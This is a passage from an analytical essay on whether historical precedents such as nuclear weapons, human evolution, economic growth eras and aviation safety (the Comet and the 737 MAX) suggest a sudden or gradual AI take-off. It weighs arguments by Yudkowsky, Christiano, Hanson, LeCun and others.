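These figures are rough. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out the rest of the bomb, and none of the figures includes the aircraft needed to deliver it. AI Impacts also had too few earlier prices to establish a trend, so it found no clear improvement in cost. This is a weaker result than finding that cost improved gradually.

The similar costs may also reflect how much the United States was willing to pay for speed. Grace suggests that atomic bombs could have been much cheaper if the country had built them more slowly, but that it kept paying more to get them sooner until they were no better value than ordinary bombs. If so, a technology can improve enormously while its cost-effectiveness hardly changes, because the buyer spends the potential savings on getting it sooner. AI companies in a race might also pay more for speed in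 this way.

The size of the jump depends on the measure. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano estimated that the wartime bombs, including development costs, cost about as much per death as firebombing, and that by 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper. One reader thought the time needed to destroy a target was a better measure, since one aircraft could now do to a city what had previously taken a fleet or a long campaign. This measure is probably more relevant to safety, because the time needed for an attack determines how long the victims have to respond.

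### Who saw it coming

How surprising the bomb was depended on whom you asked and when. Szilard read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's novel about atomic weapons, in 1932, so he understood the implications of his idea at once. He kept it secret and assigned his patent to the British Admiralty. But according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists generally thought nuclear weapons were impossible a few years before they existed.

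After the discovery of fission, the possibility of a bomb was public knowledge. In April 1939 the *New York Times* wrote about the prospect of huge fission explosions, and all five major powers in the war eventually had a nuclear programme. But experts disagreed widely about how practical a bomb would be. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated that it would need 44 tons of uranium-235. The following February, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who had considered fast neutrons, estimated a pound or two. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium.

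By July 1941 a British committee could predict the weapon fairly well. It expected a force of about 3,600 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb reached about 13,000. It was much less accurate about the cost of the factory, which it put at less than a fortieth of what the Americans eventually spent. So a well-informed physicist knew roughly what the weapon would be like about four years in advance, but had little idea how large a project it would take to build it.

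Szilard and Fermi both wanted to be "conservative" in the meantime, but they disagreed about what that meant. Fermi thought it meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions. Ord heard the same confusion in discussions of AI safety, where AI researchers call it conservative to expect slow progress and safety researchers use the word for preparing for fast progress.

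Secrecy made the bomb more of a surprise to the public and Japan, but had much less effect on the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists noticed in 1940 that prominent American physicists had stopped publishing, and a spy in London supplied a summary of the British report in September 1941. Without secrecy, newspapers could have reported the Chicago reactor and the growing stock of uranium-235, but not a weak atomic bomb, because nobody had made one.

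### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything seen on Earth. He worried that it might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that would spread the reaction around the world. Hydrogen in the sea might fuse in the same way. Oppenheimer took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later said it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Further calculations soon persuaded Teller and the others that such a reaction couldn't happen.

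Emil Konopinski and two colleagues set out the reasoning in a 1946 report. It involves another threshold, since burning spreads only if fusion supplies energy faster than the hot gas loses it as radiation. According to the report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses exceed the gains at any temperature. The scientists seem to have trusted the result. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts that, hours before Trinity, Fermi was jokingly taking bets on whether the test would destroy the world.

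An interviewer later said that Compton had been prepared to stop if the chance of catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, accepts that the report fairly conclusively rules out ignition, but finds no basis in it for such a number. The physicists had good reasons to think they were safe, but they had not measured the probability that they had made a mistake. Because of wartime secrecy, no outside scientist checked their work before the test.

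*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* uses the possibility that a large enough bomb might ignite the atmosphere to argue that gradual progress doesn't guarantee safe testing. Exploding a bomb a tenth as large, then one a fifth as large, would show only that those bombs didn't ignite it. But small tests can be very useful if they measure something that theory connects to the large one. A modest explosion could have shown whether the air lost heat as fast as Konopinski's equations predicted, much as Fermi located the threshold from readings taken below it. Similarly, a long series of harmless AI systems is weak evidence about a much stronger one unless researchers know what to measure in them.

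### Castle Bravo

Nuclear scientists did make a serious mistake of this general kind in 1954. They expected Castle Bravo, an American test of a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, to have the force of about 5 million tons of TNT, but it had three times that. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but they assumed lithium-7 would do nothing. The very fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 as well, producing tritium and a further neutron. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

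The designers had already tested a larger device than they expected Bravo to be. Ivy Mike, in 1952, exploded with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT, but it didn't use lithium, so they couldn't have discovered their error from it. They might have discovered it from a much smaller explosion with the right fuel and equally fast neutrons. How much people can learn from a test therefore depends less on its size than on whether it includes the process that will cause trouble. Testing an AI is harder because the testers don't know which processes those are.

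Ord thinks Bravo should lower our confidence in the earlier calculation about the atmosphere, because scientists from the same laboratory had more time and knowledge in 1954 and still overlooked an important reaction. With the world at risk, the chance of error in the earlier calculation needed to be well below 1 per cent. The comparison is reasonable but not exact. Bravo's designers wanted a best estimate of its yield, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues wanted an upper limit on how fast the air could burn, and made assumptions that favoured ignition. An upper limit can still hold despite many small mistakes, but not if an overlooked reaction is large enough to use up the safety margin.

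The weapon designers learned quickly from Bravo, and lithium-7 became the main ingredient of later American hydrogen bombs. They could learn from the mistake only because they survived it, and they would not have survived a mistake about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

### The chain reaction as a model for AI

Yudkowsky uses Fermi's pile as a model of an AI that improves itself. Suppose each improvement enables the AI to find, on average, k more of equal value. Progress then fades whenever people stop contributing if k is below 1, but continues without them if k is above 1. An upgrade no bigger than the last one could raise k from below 1 to above 1. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky noted that an almost critical pile had existed only an hour before the critical one.

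He called the analogy inexact from the beginning. Neutrons do the same thing in every generation, but an AI can't make the same improvement twice. Neutrons also leave the pile almost unchanged, so k stays roughly where the operators set it. Each improvement to an AI changes the system that will look for the next one, so its k could rise as the AI became more capable, or fall below 1 as it used up the easy ideas.

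*Why AI may not foom* (2013) objects that the model reveals little about how fast an AI would improve. The reaction in the pile grew quickly because neutron generations are short. If one round of AI improvement took a week, doubling would take 22 years with a k of 1.0006, but about twelve days with a k of 1.5. Crossing a threshold could therefore start either a slow or a fast take-off.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay questioned whether he could fairly use Fermi's example. One pointed out that Fermi had a precise theory and predicted the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself, while Yudkowsky offered only a general warning that Robin Hanson's economic forecasts might miss something. Another answered that Hanson's forecasts were nothing like Fermi's theory either, since they drew a rough line through a few historical events. Both seem right. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone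 Dies* treats not knowing where a threshold lies as a reason to stop, since people who don't know this can't tell how close they are to it. That is a good argument for caution if a threshold is reasonably likely, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

Christiano thinks the reasons for expecting a sudden jump were much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology. There are only a few kinds of energy, with a vast gap between chemical and nuclear. Nobody has identified a similar gap between kinds of intelligence. Physicists understood the physics well before the first bomb was built, and building the bomb took one of the largest industrial projects in history.

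The bomb's effect on the war was less clear than its explosive power. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people in a day, more than died immediately at Hiroshima. The Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria on the day of the Nagasaki bomb, and historians still can't say whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack alone would have made Japan surrender when it did. The United States was then the only nuclear power for four years, but it did not force the Soviet Union to give up its own programme. Readers of Christiano's post disagreed about why. Some thought the Americans could have won a war but chose not to start one. Others thought the Americans had too few bombs, and bombers too slow to get past Soviet fighters.

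Part of this reply may not apply to AI. The United States had to build its bombs one at a time and still had fewer than a hundred in 1948. Software is much easier to copy, so a jump in AI's ability could have large effects sooner.

Anyone relying on the nuclear precedent would need evidence that AI has a threshold of this kind and some way of measuring how near it is. The recent speed-up in AI research isn't enough to show either. In the pile, a k of 0.5 doubles the number of fissions that stray neutrons produce, because 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) is 2, yet the reaction still dies out without those neutrons. If AI research worked the same way, Lifland and his colleagues' estimate that AI was multiplying Anthropic's pace by about 1.7 would imply a k of only about 0.4. This crude comparison treats all improvements as equal and ignores delays, but it suggests that the speed-up from AI would grow more and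 more steeply if k rose gradually towards 1, which would give some warning, whereas a single new design that took k from 0.4 to 1.1 would give none.

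## Human evolution, farming and industry as precedents

Our ancestors may have crossed a threshold in general intelligence, which nobody has yet seen a machine do. Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzees' brains, and the two lineages split only about seven million years ago, yet only humans have built cities and nuclear reactors. If a modest change to an ape's brain had such large effects, a modest change to an AI might too. Robin Hanson prefers two more recent precedents, the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. The world economy grew many times faster after each.

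### How small a change made humans?

Animals have been evolving brains for about 500 million years, so the last seven million are 1.4 per cent of that time. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that the same share of the history of AI, which began in the mid-1950s, is about one year. If AI went from chimpanzee level to human level in a year, that would be a fast take-off by Christiano's test, since a chimpanzee-level AI could hardly double world output. Alexander admits that the comparison is forced, and AI research need not keep pace with evolution. His comparison of neuron counts is more useful. The number of neurons roughly quadruples from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and roughly quadruples again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, so anyone who used it to predict the effect of the second would have been badly wrong.

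In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that humans are more intelligent than *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, mostly because our brains work differently, not because they are larger. He reasons that organs change size quickly under strong selection, so evolution would have produced humans much sooner if a larger brain had been enough. Because evolution can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, he infers that a fairly small change in design can bring many new abilities at once.

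Yudkowsky also sees no sign that intelligence became much harder to improve on the way to humans. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink to save energy. Our ancestors' brains grew, so better-organised brains must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. The argument doesn't establish how much ability the extra tissue added, and it may not hold for recent evolution. He notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, which suggests that selection for size had weakened.

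### Christiano's reply and Yudkowsky's answer

Christiano, whom Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, thinks the jump came from a change in what evolution selected for. Chimpanzees don't survive by inventing things or doing science, so evolution could leave simple improvements in those skills unused for millions of years. Selection doesn't favour a trait because it will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know, even when their group gains a lot. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, and whose sales leap overnight when it finally does. AI companies want useful products from the start, so they should find each simple improvement early, while its effects are still small.

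AI Impacts concludes that, if Christiano is right, evolution could have produced an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like a human but somewhat less capable. It adds that early humans may not have been far ahead of their relatives at short-term survival and reproduction, which are what evolution selects for. It answers the argument from brain size in a similar way, saying that if extra hardware brings such large gains, companies will already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they approach human-level AI.

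In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky agrees that progress should look different when people are deliberately trying to make AI more general. But he argues that evolution selected our ancestors for things like chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the same brains could also design nuclear plants. He takes this to show that a design exists in which a small change brings very wide abilities. In his view, Christiano gives reasons why AI might not follow the same path and then assumes that progress will be smooth.

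He is right that the human brain proves such designs are possible. But the brain doesn't show how large the step would look to developers who were paid for every partial version, and Christiano's argument depends on those payments.

Ngo therefore asks whether AI developers would avoid evolution's oversights. He gives a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, but only a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AIs. For example, researchers neglected neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. An overlooked idea could cause a larger jump if somebody finds it only after computing power has become abundant.

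Training an AI is also more like evolution than like building a bridge. People choose a goal they can measure, and an automatic process works out most of the design. The abilities that matter most could therefore arise as by-products, as they did in our ancestors. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast take-off.

### Culture came later than large brains

Human brains had reached roughly their present size by about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 10,000 years ago. For most of the time between, people hunted and gathered in small groups. *Chimpanzee material culture* finds the technological gap between chimpanzees and human foragers "surprisingly narrow, at least for food-getting". Much of our advantage must therefore come from knowledge that people learn from one another and add to. On this view, civilisation took thousands of generations to develop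 even after a better brain had made it possible.

Knowledge can accumulate only if people copy it accurately. Ngo cites research by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how the value of culture depends on this accuracy. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill reaches ten people on average, counting its inventor. At 95 per cent it reaches twenty. The formula is 1 ÷ (1 − k), as for the length of the chains in Fermi's pile, but here k is the chance of a correct copy. Slightly better learners can therefore preserve far more knowledge, which is a reason to expect a threshold even if evolution improves learning smoothly.

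Language models have had access to much of humanity's written knowledge from the start, so they already have a benefit that our ancestors had to build up slowly. That makes a second jump from the same cause less likely. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects a related version of the analogy, in which AI training will produce something that improves much faster than training can, just as evolution produced human minds that learned much faster than evolution could. One important difference is that nearly everything an animal learned before culture died with it, whereas AI developers can already save and copy what a system has learned.

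Yudkowsky replies that culture was slow only by human standards. People went from farming villages to building AI in ten thousand years, with no new kind of brain, and evolution could hardly have responded in that time. If an AI began to accumulate its own knowledge much faster than people could follow, its makers would also have little time to respond. The history of culture is reassuring only if AI accumulates knowledge at something like a human pace.

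Alexander set out both sides and thought the comparison with apes should not carry much weight. That seems fair for questions about timing, since one case with several plausible explanations can't establish a probability.

### Hanson's three eras of growth

Hanson looks for a pattern in total economic output. Nobody recorded output for most of history, so he estimates it mainly from population. This works for early periods because most people lived close to subsistence. The economic historian Brad DeLong (2026) writes in *WEEK 2*, part of a course on economic history, that better technology in those periods led to more people rather than better lives.

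Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. He concluded that growth had been roughly exponential within each of three eras, with output doubling at roughly regular intervals. He gave a plainer account ten years later in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum. The last row of the table applies the same ratios to the present economy.

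| Era | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the era before | Length of the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 224,000 years | – | – |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times | A few thousand years |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times | A few hundred years |
| A further era, if the pattern holds | Three weeks to three months | 60 to 250 times | A few months to five years |

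Fifteen years is about 5,500 days, which gives 22 days when divided by 250 and 91 days when divided by 60. Hanson's own range in 2008 was shorter, at a week to a month, which fits his preferred model. In that model, industry has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has not yet reached.

Each transition was also short compared with the doubling time of the era before. The change to farming took perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the 224,000 years in which the foraging economy doubled, and the change to industry took about a third of the 900 years in which the farming economy doubled. The industrial economy doubles in about 15 years, so a transition that took a third of that time would last five years. This agrees with Hanson's description of a new transition as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, in which output would be doubling annually within three years of the first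 noticeable change and might grow a millionfold in two more years.

Hanson's model allows a transition to be sharp or smooth. If x is the output of the old way of growing and y that of the new, total output is

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two add up. When a is very large, the economy switches abruptly to whichever is bigger, and when a is close to 0, the change is very slow. The best-fitting value was 2.4 for farming, a sharp change, and 0.094 for industry, a smooth one. Hanson attributes the difference to farmers and foragers competing for the same land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories supplied better tools for farms.

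### How far to trust the pattern

Two transitions are a tiny sample. Suppose someone in 1700 had known about the change to farming and assumed the next speed-up would also be 250-fold. They would have expected output to double every 3.6 years under industry, about four times too fast.

Hanson's forecasts have also changed a good deal with his methods. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) forecast a new doubling time of between one month and four years. The 2000 version of the paper gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks by his preferred method, but about 18 days to four years if the eras simply add up. The abstract of a later version of Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* gives a doubling time in days. Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that nobody could know the next doubling time so precisely from so little evidence.

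Hanson tested the model by fitting it only to data from before 1900. The simpler version predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and his preferred version predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. These results are respectable, but they test how well the model follows an era already under way and don't show whether it can predict the next one. The preferred version has since done worse. It put the halfway point of the change to industry at 2020 and predicted that output would then be doubling about every twelve and a half years. The last doubling before then took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

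The early data are weaker still. Hanson's doubling time for foraging depends heavily on the only two population estimates he used for the period before 10,000 BC: about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million some 750,000 years ago. Even the later figures involve a lot of guesswork. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled a widely used set of population figures, jokingly admitting that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky".

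Roodman started at 10,000 BC for this reason, and found that a single accelerating curve fits the record well. On such a curve, growth gets faster as the economy gets bigger. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* gives the equation as

growth rate = s × yᴮ

where y is output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is more than 0, each doubling takes less time than the last, and output reaches infinity at a definite date. Roodman's best estimate of that date was 2047. On his graph, farming and industry are only "gentle ripples" in a long climb.

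But the single curve fits the Industrial Revolution poorly. When Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 per cent of his simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high given what came before, which suggests that the nineteenth century did break with the past. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the curve implies. Hanson had also tried a curve of this kind, and its average error was 10 per cent, compared with under 2 per cent for his model of separate eras. But the model with eras has more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier.

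Curves that reach infinity have a poor record as forecasts. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, apparently joking, used one to project that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* leaves open whether growth came in distinct eras or followed one curve, but treats the much faster growth of the last two centuries as beyond dispute. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues that people who trust neither model should still allow some chance of another acceleration, because growth has sped up so much before. The data support this modest conclusion better than they support a doubling time of two weeks.

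### Sudden for whom, and led by whom?

People can cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for a gradual take-off, because it lasted for generations and no single year stands out, or for a sudden one, because it took only a fraction of the time in which the farming economy used to double. Under Christiano's test, which can compare transitions at such different speeds, a transition is fast if output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* finds that this happened between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely also between 10,000 and 4000 BC. By this test farming was a fast transition and industry a slow one, although the result for farming depends on the same doubtful figures.

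Hanson's forecast would probably count as fast, even in its smoother version. In his model, output would grow by only about 50 to 80 per cent in the four years before the first one-year doubling. People call him a gradualist mostly because of who he thinks would cause the change.

He expects many contributors because a complicated system rarely improves much when only one part does. Doubling a computer's power makes writing a letter only slightly easier. Most improvements are small and come from the people who build and use things, so the world economy, which has more parts and users than anything else, should improve most smoothly. He notes that no single technology visibly changed world growth between 1950 and 2003. Even a revolution in manufacturing would directly affect less than a tenth of the American economy.

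Human labour is the exception, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Hanson thinks machines that could do most mental work would start a new era even if they were no cleverer than people, because factories could make them much faster than parents and schools can produce workers. Growth would then come from enormous numbers of ordinary machine workers across the economy, without any single machine having to outthink the rest of the world.

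Yudkowsky thinks this leaves out the most important possibility, better minds. No number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work, so he expects improvements in the quality of AI to matter far more than the number of copies. Hanson replied that he had left out better minds to keep his model simple, and did not mean that their effect was negligible. His figures are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if one company's AI became much more capable than everyone else's.

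A change can have many contributors and still leave some people behind. Only a small part of the world's population took up farming at first, but farming communities grew so fast that they soon made up most of the population. If AI competes with people for the same work and resources, as farmers competed with foragers for land, farming is a closer precedent than industry, even if thousands of companies contribute to AI.

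## Aircraft: a technology improved through tests and accidents

A long AI take-off helps only if people use the time to find and correct their mistakes. Gradualists expect them to, and their favourite example is the aeroplane. Early aircraft killed many of the people who flew them, but airliners are now among the safest ways to travel. Engineers tested parts, built whole aircraft, investigated crashes and changed their designs, without first working out a complete theory of safe flight.

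### Pinker's and LeCun's argument

Pinker argues in Popular Science that AI is like any other technology, in that engineers develop it in small steps, test it before use and keep adjusting it. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down"; they just call it building bridges. But Russell has spent years warning about advanced AI, and he means that AI research ought to work like this, not that it already does.

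In his 2019 essay, Pinker noted that death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credited governments and engineers, who used accident statistics to improve rules and designs.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has compared worrying about human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one (Fortune, 2023). In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he said it would be stupid to build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people on it without testing it, and hope it didn't blow up. He said nobody will build superintelligence that way either.

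LeCun gave the fullest version of this argument in 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said two-engine airliners can fly halfway round the world because engineers refined turbojets for decades, not because somebody discovered a general principle of turbojet safety. He expects developers to start with AI about as clever as a cat, give it guardrails, correct the ones that fail and then build something cleverer. He thinks making AI better will also make it safer, as with turbojets.

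LeCun is less confident about the AI that companies now sell. He told Fridman that large language models are not controllable, and he hopes for a different design that could act only in ways that satisfy fixed objectives. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses his view that human-level AI still needs several conceptual breakthroughs. If companies reach superintelligence with language models instead, his argument is much less reassuring than the comparison with turbojets suggests.

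Several of Pinker's premises were also wrong or are now out of date. He wrote in 2018 that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, and he thought one would be commercially dubious. But DeepMind had been working towards it since 2010 and OpenAI since 2015. He wrote that self-driving cars weren't ready for city streets, but Waymo's driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. He described each AI system as an "idiot savant" with little ability to tackle problems it wasn't set up to solve, but a single model can now write software, prove theorems and give medical advice. Companies still improve AI in steps, as he said. However, he assumed that nobody would be racing to build a general system, and a race gives companies a reason to cut short the testing his argument relies on.

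### How common the argument is

Few optimists in one study of podcast interviews relied mainly on the engineering argument. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. They found 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens human survival, of which 87 were optimistic. Only two speakers based their optimism mainly on developers adding controls step by step. Ten argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, eight that the real danger is human misuse, and five that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave us.

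Guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample, and some of the ten also mentioned that progress is gradual, so the count of two is probably too low. Still, most of these optimists relied on claims that could be wrong even if engineers are very good at correcting mistakes. Rapid progress directly undermines the claim that superintelligence is far away, but it undermines the engineering argument only if it leaves too little time for corrections.

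Koçak and colleagues also compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who likens permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. They trace the clash between these analogies to a more basic disagreement about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety work to keep up. The two men also disagree about whether people could recover from the worst failures. More statistics about aircraft won't settle either question, but the history of aviation shows what engineers needed in order to learn from their failures.

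### From gliders to airliners

The Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a sudden advance. Understanding AI points out that few people know about the years of work before and after it. Wilbur and Orville Wright flew their first glider in 1900, mostly as an unmanned kite. Their second, in 1901, produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They had used the standard formula:

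lift = k × S × V² × C

Here S is the area of the wing, V is the speed of the air, C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant. Engineers had long used 0.005 for k. The Wrights worked out that it was closer to 0.0033, so the old value overstated lift by about 50%. To get better values for C, they built a wind tunnel out of a wooden box and tested as many as 200 small model wings. Their 1902 glider made hundreds of flights over soft sand. It tended to slide sideways into the ground, so they gave it a movable rudder.

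On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers' powered aircraft made four flights, the longest of which lasted 59 seconds, before a gust of wind wrecked it. The aircraft had been very hard to control, and the brothers spent two more years on new versions before one could stay up for over half an hour. In 1908 a propeller broke during a demonstration for the US Army, and the crash killed Orville's passenger. The first scheduled passenger service by aeroplane began in Florida in 1914, ten years after the first flight. Even if the 1903 flights were a jump in ability, the first aircraft was almost useless, and its faults endangered only the people who flew it and anyone standing nearby.

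Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had less success with a different method. His unmanned models flew for more than half a mile in 1896, and he then built a much larger version to carry a pilot. It fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903. Langley blamed the launching gear, but later engineers thought the enlarged frame was too weak. Making an aircraft four times as large in every dimension increases its wing area 16-fold and its weight 64-fold, so each square foot of wing has to carry four times as much. AI developers who test a method on a small model before using it on a large one can have a similar problem, and they have no equally simple rule for predicting what will change.

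### How much safer flying became

Passenger flying was still dangerous when jets arrived in the 1950s. The nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation cites Boeing figures of more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures early in the jet age and fewer than five by 1969. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) gives ten-year averages for four generations of Western-built jets, while the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), publishes five-year averages.

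| Period | Fatal accidents per million flights | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early jet age | Over 35 | Flight Safety Foundation |
| 1969 | Under 5 | Flight Safety Foundation |
| Ten years to about 1981, first-generation jets | 2.45 | Airbus |
| Ten years to about 2008, second-generation jets | 1.11 | Airbus |
| 2012–2016, all airlines | 0.29 | IATA |
| 2021–2025, all airlines | 0.18 | IATA |
| 2016–2025, third-generation jets | 0.14 | Airbus |
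| 2016–2025, fourth-generation jets | 0.04 | Airbus |

The sources count different aircraft and accidents, so small differences between them mean little. Airbus gives a rate of 0.09 for 2025. This excludes the June crash of a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators hadn't yet established the cause. Including it would raise the rate to 0.11. The long-term improvement is far too large for such choices to matter. The rate fell from 5 in 1969 to 0.09 in 2025, which is almost six halvings, or about one every ten years.

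Many improvements targeted a particular kind of crash. The third generation of jets added better navigation displays and warnings about high ground, and flew into the ground 87 per cent less often than the second. The fourth added computers that stop pilots from exceeding safe limits, and had 91 per cent fewer fatal accidents from loss of control than the third. The aviation data firm Cirium calculates that one passenger died for every 3.5 million carried in 2000–2009, and one for every 27 million in 2020–2024.

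In an editor's note to LeCun's remarks, TIME pointed out that this trial and error killed thousands of passengers. The aviation industry could keep learning because each crash killed at most a few hundred people.

### The Comet and the correction loop

The British de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner. Its failures in 1954 show each step of aviation's correction loop, in which engineers test a machine, see it fail and fix it before the next attempt.

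1. Component test: de Havilland pumped up a section of the fuselage, the aircraft's body, to twice the normal cabin pressure. It later put the same section through about 18,000 ordinary cycles of pressure before the metal failed.
2. Full-scale test: the prototype first flew in July 1949, and test flights continued for more than two years. Nobody put a complete fuselage through thousands of pressure cycles.
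3. Certification: the British authorities approved the Comet in early 1952, and the airline BOAC began carrying passengers that May.
4. Incident reporting: in January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35 people. BOAC stopped its Comet flights at once.
5. Investigation: the Royal Navy raised much of the wreckage from the seabed. Government engineers put another complete Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. The fuselage split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, and the crack had started at the corner of a window.
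6. Fleet-wide fix: de Havilland redesigned the aircraft with thicker metal and rounder windows. The new version entered service in 1958.

BOAC resumed Comet flights in March 1954, before anybody knew what had caused the crash near Elba. Engineers had made about sixty changes to the aircraft, many of them to guard against fire. The changes were sensible guesses, but none of them dealt with the cracks. Sixteen days after flights resumed, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

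De Havilland had also drawn the wrong conclusion from its component test. Stretching the metal at twice the normal pressure had left it slightly compressed around the corners of the windows, which slowed the growth of cracks. The aircraft that airlines flew had never been stretched this way, and nobody had noticed that their metal differed from the metal tested. The test section lasted about 18,000 cycles, but the two Comets that broke up had made only about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights.

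Neither Comet carried a flight recorder. David Warren, an Australian scientist who took part in discussions of the crashes, proposed a device that would record what happened in the cockpit, and airliners now carry such recorders as standard. Manufacturers also began to test complete fuselages for metal fatigue. These changes helped later airliners unrelated to the Comet.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In late 2010 Airbus began selling a version of its A320 that used less fuel. Boeing responded by fitting larger engines to its 737, which had first flown in 1967, instead of designing a new aircraft. At steep angles the engines on this new version, the 737 MAX, tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push it down automatically. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount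 of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful and extended it to low speeds. The software relied on a single sensor and could act repeatedly. Officials at the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), didn't know about the changes when they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a fault and respond within seconds, but its simulator tests reproduced only the unwanted movement, without the alarms that a broken sensor would also set off.

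In October 2018 a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew saved the aircraft by switching off the motor that MCAS used, but didn't mention this in the maintenance log. The next day the same aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing 189 people. Boeing and the FAA sent out instructions for switching off the motor and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. That December the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it.

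The next crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't correct its angle by hand. Within three days regulators had grounded the MAX almost everywhere. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time they detect a steep angle and can't overpower the pilots. Pilots also have to train in a simulator.

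Learning from tests and accidents did eventually make the 737 MAX safer, but only after 346 deaths. The process had failed earlier because commercial pressure gave Boeing a reason to present a large change as a small one. The MAX was also a very gradual development of an aircraft that had been in service for half a century. Because it seemed so familiar, regulators and pilots looked less closely at what was new. AI companies that release a slightly better model every few months could also overlook what is new in each one.

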